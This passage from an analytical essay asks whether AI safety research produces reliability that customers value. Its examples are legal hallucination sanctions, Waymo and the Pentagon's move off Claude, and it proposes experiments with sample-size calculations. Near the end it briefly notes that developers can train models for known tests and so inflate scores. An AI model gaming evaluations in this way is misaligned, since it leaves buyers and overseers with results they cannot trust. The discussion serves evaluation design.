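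Rivals can copy this kind of reliability quickly. By October a public index listed more than 170 decision models from many developers. Demir also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on Jev's probabilities for 10,000 questions, which took about 90 minutes on one graphics card. The copy was about as accurate as Jev (63.8% against 63.9%), chose wrong descriptions about as often, and was better calibrated. Lawyers may be willing to pay for calibration, but TypeSafe could find it hard to charge much for it because a customer can reproduce it in an afternoon.

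### What a false citation costs

Demir knows of no estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check. Court penalties are a rough starting point for one. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin listed 712 decisions about AI-invented material at the end of 2025. Demir reports that the database listed 2,203 by 19 October 2026, including 933 in which someone had cited a real authority for something it didn't support.

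Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026. Of these, 116 recorded professional sanctions and 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000.

This example uses some invented numbers to estimate the expected fine per brief when the penalty is $3,000. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each with the same independent chance of being made up, and nobody checks them. Suppose also that courts catch and fine one in ten of the briefs with false citations. At GPT-5.1's rate, about 74% of briefs would contain at least one false citation, and the expected fine would be about $223 per brief. At the best GPT-4o rate, about 22% would, and the expected fine would be about $66.

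The more reliable model would therefore save about $157 a brief, which is probably far more than the cost of running either model. But if checking all 20 citations takes 90 minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, it costs $450, so a lawyer who worried only about fines wouldn't check the brief, even with the worse model.

A client who loses a case because a lawyer cited invented cases may lose far more than the lawyer has to pay. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a New York judge entered judgment against a company because its lawyer had repeatedly cited invented cases. In October the judge ordered the lawyer personally to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The ABA Journal reports that two lawyers in Oregon had to pay $110,000 in a case that the judge called a "notorious outlier".

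Courts punish the lawyer, and sometimes the client, but not the company that sold the tool. In April 2026 a federal appeals court removed a lawyer from a drug case after he relied on Westlaw's CoCounsel. His briefs contained quotations that appear in no legal authority, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* (2026). Such errors hurt the seller only if customers leave, and other customers often can't tell which product was at fault. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 database entries. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 14 mentioned Claude. These counts don't show that Claude is safer, because the database doesn't show how many lawyers use each.

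The lawyers caught submitting AI errors to courts mostly work at small firms, which are not the biggest buyers of AI tools. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 American cases up to October 2025, and 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Large firms may check their filings better or use better tools, or they may appear in fewer of the cases where judges find such errors.

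When the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys assessed AI tools, its senior associates prioritized reliable citations and drafting long documents, while trainees wanted clear explanations and usable first drafts. In a survey by Ivo, which sells contract-review software and so has an interest in the subject, one legal buyer said that hallucination and legal accuracy "seem nearly impossible to evaluate".

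Insurance premiums could reflect the cost of errors better than fines do, because a malpractice insurer may also have to pay when a client loses money. If an insurer charged firms less for using a tool with a lower measured error rate, the discount would show what that reliability was worth to the insurer. A seller could provide similar evidence by agreeing in its contracts to pay for its tool's mistakes. LexisNexis's narrow promise about linked citations covers much less than that.

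### Drug trials and driverless cars

Medical buyers have even stronger reasons to want a model that abstains when it should. Demir cites a comparison in which most models struggled to recognise that the correct answer to a medical question was missing. But one of the clearest accounts of a medical company choosing a model is mainly about speed. Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic, evaluated many models for preparing clinical trial paperwork and built its system around Claude. According to Kahn, compiling a trial report now takes 10 to 15 minutes instead of 12 to 15 weeks.

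Novo Nordisk presumably wouldn't use a model that filled its reports with errors. But it also has expert staff who can check the reports, and the model saves so much time that the company would still finish them sooner even with several weeks of checking. The account includes no error rate for Claude or the models it beat, so it doesn't show that reliability decided the purchase. It also doesn't show what a hospital or a medical regulator would require before a model advised on patients.

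Driverless cars are a useful comparison because outsiders can count miles and crashes. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is the company's own analysis, but the claim is far more specific than "uniquely suited", and outsiders can dispute it. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week.

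That month California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Waymo said nobody was hurt. Its cars had also failed together in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) reports that some stopped in the road with their hazard lights on and that the company suspended service for the day. The remote staff who help the cars seem to have had too many calls at once.

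Neither failure would change the average number of injuries per mile much. But because the cars share software, one unusual situation can make many of them fail at the same time, while human drivers would make a variety of mistakes. A bank or hospital that uses one language model for everything takes a similar risk.

California's response also shows the value of failure analysis. Because the state knew where the cars had failed, it could ban them from those roads and leave them running on city streets. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country because of this one failure mode. If it had found and fixed the problem first, it might have kept its freeway business.

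Carchidi argues that machine learning won't enter the most safety-critical work until it can offer guarantees, and wants the US government to spend $1.5 billion over five years on systems that combine machine learning with older, rule-based methods. If he is right, high-stakes buyers may eventually pay for reliability that comes from a different technology rather than from safety research on today's language models. But a guarantee may not always be necessary. Waymo can't promise that its cars will handle every situation, yet regulators and passengers have accepted them on city streets.

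The comparison has limits as evidence for AI safety research. Avoiding crashes is part of a driverless car's basic job, so Waymo would have to work on it whatever it thought about AI safety. California could keep the cars off a road until it was satisfied, whereas a lawyer can start using a chatbot without anyone's permission. Charlotin's 2,203 entries can't be turned into an error rate to compare with Waymo's, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings passed unchallenged.

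### Why businesses choose Claude

The headline of Kahn's profile credits Anthropic's focus on safety with helping it win over big business. Figures that Anthropic and OpenAI gave investors in 2025 put revenue from selling direct access to their models at $3.1 billion for Anthropic and $2.9 billion for OpenAI. A survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, gave Anthropic about a third of the business market, compared with 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. OpenAI disputed the survey's reliability, and market share doesn't show why customers chose Claude.

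The companies' own explanations for choosing Claude are mostly about performance. The design company Figma picked Claude for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps because Claude's code was "consistently impressive". Figma still used OpenAI's and Google's models for other features, so it seems to have chosen a model for each job. IBM liked Claude's ability to work with old programming languages that banks and insurers still depend on. Amazon had also built Claude into its cloud services, so existing Amazon customers could adopt it easily.

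Some of the evidence does favour safety. Kahn reports that many business customers thought Claude was harder to push into revealing company secrets or producing hate speech. This benefit comes from safeguards that Anthropic developed partly to stop people from misusing its models.

Kahn also found that most businesses would pay more for even a slight advantage in accuracy on essential tasks. This is some evidence for the third link, that buyers value reliability, but a model that makes fewer mistakes in a spreadsheet may simply be more capable. Price also mattered. An IBM executive said that its coding product needed Claude to satisfy users, but would probably have been too expensive if IBM had built it only on Claude.

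Anthropic's growth would be better evidence that customers value safety if they had stayed with Claude after it lost its lead in coding. OpenAI and Google overtook it on some coding tests in late 2025, but by the end of November a new Claude model again topped most rankings, so customers had little time to show whether they would have stayed for safety alone.

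## Studies that would test the claim

Sales figures can't separate the value of safety research from the value of better coding, because customers buy both in one model, but designed studies could. Each of the four studies below tests one link, with a result chosen in advance that would count against it. The exact thresholds are judgement calls, and it matters more that they are set before anyone sees the data.

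### Where reliability techniques came from

The evidence that safety research yields usable techniques relies heavily on RLHF. For a fairer sample, researchers should choose the techniques before looking into their origins. They could list about 40 that measurably reduce errors in current products, such as abstention rewards, training against prompt injections, web search and agreement checks. They would then trace each technique to the first project that made it work and record that project's purpose from documents written at the time. Later accounts are less trustworthy, because a company may start calling old product work "safety research" once safety becomes a selling point. Two people should classify each project independently, with a "mixed" category for cases like InstructGPT.

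Working backwards from successes leaves out the failures, so the researchers should also draw random samples of safety projects and ordinary product projects from the same years. They should compare how many projects in each sample reached a product within five years and what the projects cost. The safety sample could start from the 383 company papers that Strauss and colleagues counted.

It is harder to know what would have happened without the safety project. One clue is how soon a product team independently developed an equivalent technique. Link 1 would be doubtful if safety projects had produced fewer than one in ten of the techniques, or if product teams had matched most of them within a year. With 40 techniques, a share of around half would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the study could distinguish half from hardly any, but not from 40%.

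### One base model, trained three ways

Testing the second link requires an experiment on an open base model. Researchers would train three versions to follow instructions. The plain version would get only that training, the treated version would also get one safety technique, and the matched version would get more ordinary training at the same cost as the technique. Comparing the treated version with the plain one would show whether the technique works, and comparing it with the matched one would show whether it works better than spending the same money on more ordinary training.

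Each version needs several training runs, because two runs of one recipe can differ by chance. The team should repeat the experiment with larger base models to see whether the gain persists as models improve. The team should also give every version the simple agreement check that Kalai and colleagues tested. If the treated version's advantage then disappears, a buyer could get the same benefit from the check without the technique.

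The researchers should report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends defining exactly what a test measures and measuring its components separately. The researchers should also count serious errors separately. Rabanser and colleagues keep rule-breaking out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

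Link 2 would fail for a technique if the results ruled out a 3-percentage-point reduction in wrong answers compared with the matched version. It would also fail if the technique lost so many right answers that an office with L = 4 would be worse off. Finding no difference isn't enough to reject the link, since small studies often miss real differences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by setting in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. It also compares two samples from the same model, where a sound method should find no difference.

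### How many answers it takes

Suppose the matched version gets 10% of questions wrong and the treated version 7%. The number of independent answers needed from each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it does exist. The sum is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0651) / 0.0009, or about 1,350 answers per model. Smaller differences and rarer errors take many more:

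| Error rates to tell apart | Independent answers per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 10% and 7% | about 1,350 |
| 10% and 9% | about 13,500 |
| 1% and 0.7% | about 14,700 |

The last row is a problem for high-stakes buyers, who care most about models that are rarely wrong.

Asking both models the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because models tend to fail on the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for comparing models question by question. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, about 690 shared questions are enough to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 7% one.

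This is feasible. If an expert needs five minutes to mark an answer, marking all 2,700 takes 225 hours, or about three weeks for two people. An AI grader would be cheaper but would make its own errors. Suppose it misses 20% of wrong answers and marks 5% of right ones as wrong. The two models would then appear to have error rates of 12.5% and 10.25%, and the study would need about 3,100 answers from each. The international network's guidance therefore calls for checking automated grades against human ones on a representative sample.

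A study with many measures is also likely to find some differences by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, twenty independent comparisons with no real differences have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every pair of models, including pairs a researcher might leave out of the report.

### Why impressions can't settle it

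In March 2026 the Pentagon began testing which replacement models its staff liked best. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that the test relied on 25 "power users" in five military commands. A senior official said resistance to trying other models had been lower than expected, but gave no figures.

Twenty-five experienced users can judge which model is quick, pleasant and suited to their work, but they can't tell a 10% error rate from a 7% one by impression. Suppose a user asks each model 20 questions and spots every mistake. The model with the 10% error rate makes more mistakes only 52% of the time. The two tie 22% of the time, and the model with the 7% error rate makes more mistakes 26% of the time. If the user spots only one mistake in five, there is an even chance that she notices none from either model.

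Asking users what they remember is a poor substitute for checking the model's output. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports that 22% of the 300 staff who returned diaries recalled a false or misleading statement from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, 43% recalled none, and most of the rest were unsure or didn't answer. The department couldn't tell whether those who left the question blank had failed to recognise hallucinations or didn't want to answer.

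Collecting more answers from the same people doesn't solve the problem. One analyst asks about the same region, words her questions in the same way and applies the same standard each time, so her answers resemble one another. Suppose each model has its own 25 users and each user checks 54 answers, making 1,350 per model. If two answers from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,350 are worth only

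1,350 / (1 + 53 × 0.1) ≈ 214

independent answers. The chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 7% falls from 80% to about 20%. Even with thousands of answers each, 25 such users could never be worth more than 250 independent answers.

The effect is large in practice. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error, the usual measure of an average's uncertainty. Having every user try every model removes some of the problem, because a strict marker is then strict with all of them. But a user whose work suits one model would still distort the result, so the study needs more users, not just more questions.

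### What buyers would give up

Unlike Lushenko's survey, a test of the third link should make people do the work first and then choose with something at stake.

About 60 serving or retired analysts would answer questions from realistic files, declassified or invented. The researchers would know the right answers. Some files would contain no answer, and some would contain prompt injections. Each analyst would use two models in random order through the same interface, with the models' names hidden, and would do some tasks without AI. At the end, the analysts would guess which model was which, because a familiar writing style can reveal a model's identity.

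The main measure would be how long an analyst takes to reach a correct answer and confirm it in the source. A fast model would do badly if its answers took a long time to check. If the time saved by using one model instead of the other has a standard deviation of 10 minutes across analysts, 60 analysts are enough to detect an average saving of about 3.6 minutes. They are too few to compare how often the models make rare errors, so the training experiment would measure that instead.

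Analysts and purchasing officials would then choose separately among models that differed in accuracy, speed, refusals, usage limits and price. The officials would have a fixed budget, and the analysts would have to spend another day working with the model they chose. The researchers would vary usage limits independently of error rates, because the two did not vary independently in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Both groups would choose once before seeing the measured results and once after.

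Link 3 would fail if most buyers saw the results and still picked a faster or less restricted model, even though it took longer to produce a verified answer. If they switched to the reliable model only after seeing the results, the demand would be real, but a developer couldn't profit from it until somebody published such results.

Existing government trials have weaker designs. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), a trial of Copilot with 20,000 British civil servants found savings of 26 minutes a day, but it relied on users' own reports and had no formal comparison group. The department's own trial surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users and put the saving at 19 minutes, but it had no measurements from before the trial, and managers or colleagues had often picked the users. An Australian government trial with more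 than 5,765 licences also let agencies nominate their staff.

The Department for Business and Trade collected diaries from Copilot users and also watched a few people work. In the diaries, users reported saving time on data analysis, but in the observed sessions they took 25 minutes on a spreadsheet task that non-users finished in under 21, and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy against the non-users' 2.7. Copilot users did much better at summarising reports, taking 13 minutes against the non-users' 42, with higher accuracy. Only 11 people took part, so the figures are weak evidence about Copilot itself, but they are a good reason to time people's work as well as asking them about it.

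Randomised trials of AI are no longer unusual. The Center for Global Development reports that AI features in about one in five trials registered in 2026 with two large economics and development registries, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. British government guidance also favours randomised trials for new AI products, according to Global Government Forum's *New guidance issued to help UK government departments evaluate AI’s impact*. The guidance doesn't cover how to test a tool's accuracy or safety, so an agency would need to combine it with guidance on testing models.

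### How long a lead lasts

To test the fourth link, researchers would start tracking models each time a developer published a reliability technique. Every month, they would give that developer's best model and its strongest rival's best model fresh questions from the same private pool. They would also record prices, and market shares on platforms that sell several developers' models.

The lead would end when the gap stayed below 1 percentage point for two months running, because monthly scores are noisy. With 1,350 separate questions per model, a steady lead of 3 points has about a 3% chance of looking smaller than 1 point in any given month, so a one-month rule would produce at least one false ending over two years about half the time. If a lead is still open when the study stops, the researchers should count it as lasting at least that long, since dropping it would make leads look shorter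 than they are.

Rivals may learn a method before publication, for instance by hiring someone who worked on it, so the study should also measure each lead from the day the technique first appeared in a product. It would be useful to compare leads in reliability with leads in coding. If reliability leads disappear just as quickly, safety research gives a developer no special protection from competition.

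Link 4 would fail if the typical lead lasted less than six months, or if customers never paid more or bought more while it lasted. The short leads already seen on prompt injection and hallucination don't establish that the typical lead is short. People noticed them because the rankings changed, and a lead that lasted three years would have attracted less attention.

### Learning from the Pentagon's change of models

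The Pentagon moved its work off Claude in stages, so for several months some units used new models while others still used Claude. Researchers could compare how error rates changed in the two groups. Suppose errors fell from 10 to 8 per 100 answers in units that had switched, while errors in units that hadn't switched fell from 10 to 9 over the same weeks because staff were getting better at using AI. Researchers would subtract the second drop from the first and estimate that switching reduced errors by one per 100 answers.

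That works only if the early units would also have improved by one error had they kept Claude. The order in which units moved makes this doubtful. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* quotes a rule that allowed exemptions only for "mission-critical" work with "no viable alternative", so units that moved late may have had harder or more urgent jobs. Others may have chosen to delay. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes users who were stalling, and some who planned to return to Claude once the dispute was over. Their work probably suited Claude unusually well.

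The software changed along with the model. Parts of Palantir's Maven platform needed rebuilding, and Vincent notes that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between the Pentagon's classified and unclassified systems. The replacements were also newer. If every developer halved its error rate in six months, a September model from any of them would make half as many errors as a March version of Claude, even if the developers were equally good at any given time.

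Users also need time to adjust to a new model. Kahn, one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, told Scientific American she worried that users would over-rely on the new model slightly more at first, because they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while it made different ones. A comparison based on the errors users reported could then favour the new model because they missed more of its mistakes.

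Nobody can now run the comparison live, because the department has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a spokesperson cited in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. But if the department kept logs, researchers with clearance could take a random sample of old requests with Claude's answers, and put each request to the version of a rival's model that was available in the month it was made. Experts would mark both sets of answers without knowing which model wrote them. This design avoids differences between units and between model generations, and it doesn't require access to Claude. The sample should include only the opening request of each conversation, because later ones depend on Claude's earlier answers. The comparison would still favour Claude on requests that staff had learned to word for it.

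The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises planning an evaluation as early as possible. If the Pentagon had randomized the order in which similar units switched models, and measured their errors beforehand, it would have had a much better experiment at little extra cost. It would still have learned only which model worked better, and the training experiment would be needed to show whether safety research was the reason.

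### Secrecy, changing models and known tests

Developers keep their training methods secret, so outsiders can run the training experiment only on open models, and the results may not carry over to the strongest closed ones. A developer could run it internally if an outside evaluator held the questions and published the analysis plan first. Armed forces could do the same with an independent team with security clearances, which would publish the thresholds first and then report only whether each model had met them. They should commit to publishing the outcome before they know it. The official who described the Pentagon's test of power users said only that the Pentagon might consider releasing the final evaluation, so it could still withhold an unflattering one.

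Models also change during a study. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) draw on interviews with 16 practitioners to recommend shared task libraries and testing systems that record every version. Researchers should use a fixed version where they can, and ask a hosted model the same few questions every week to catch unannounced changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* treats all wordings of a question as a single unit because they aren't independent questions.

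The Pentagon aims to deploy new models within 30 days of release, so a year-long study of one model would be nearly useless to its buyers. A test of 1,350 answers per model can fit into a month if the questions and graders are ready beforehand. Slower studies should examine techniques, which outlast any one model version.

If developers know the test, they can train for it, either deliberately or by accidentally including the questions in their training data. The international network suggests keeping questions or answers private. NIST has gone further with a programme that runs volunteered models on unseen data in a sealed environment, though its first three tasks are all image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Even private questions may be revealed if an agency sends them to a model on a developer's servers. An agency that can run the model on its own machines can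 reuse its questions. It can also write a matching set in the style of a public test, and treat a much better score on the public version as a sign that the developer has trained for the test.
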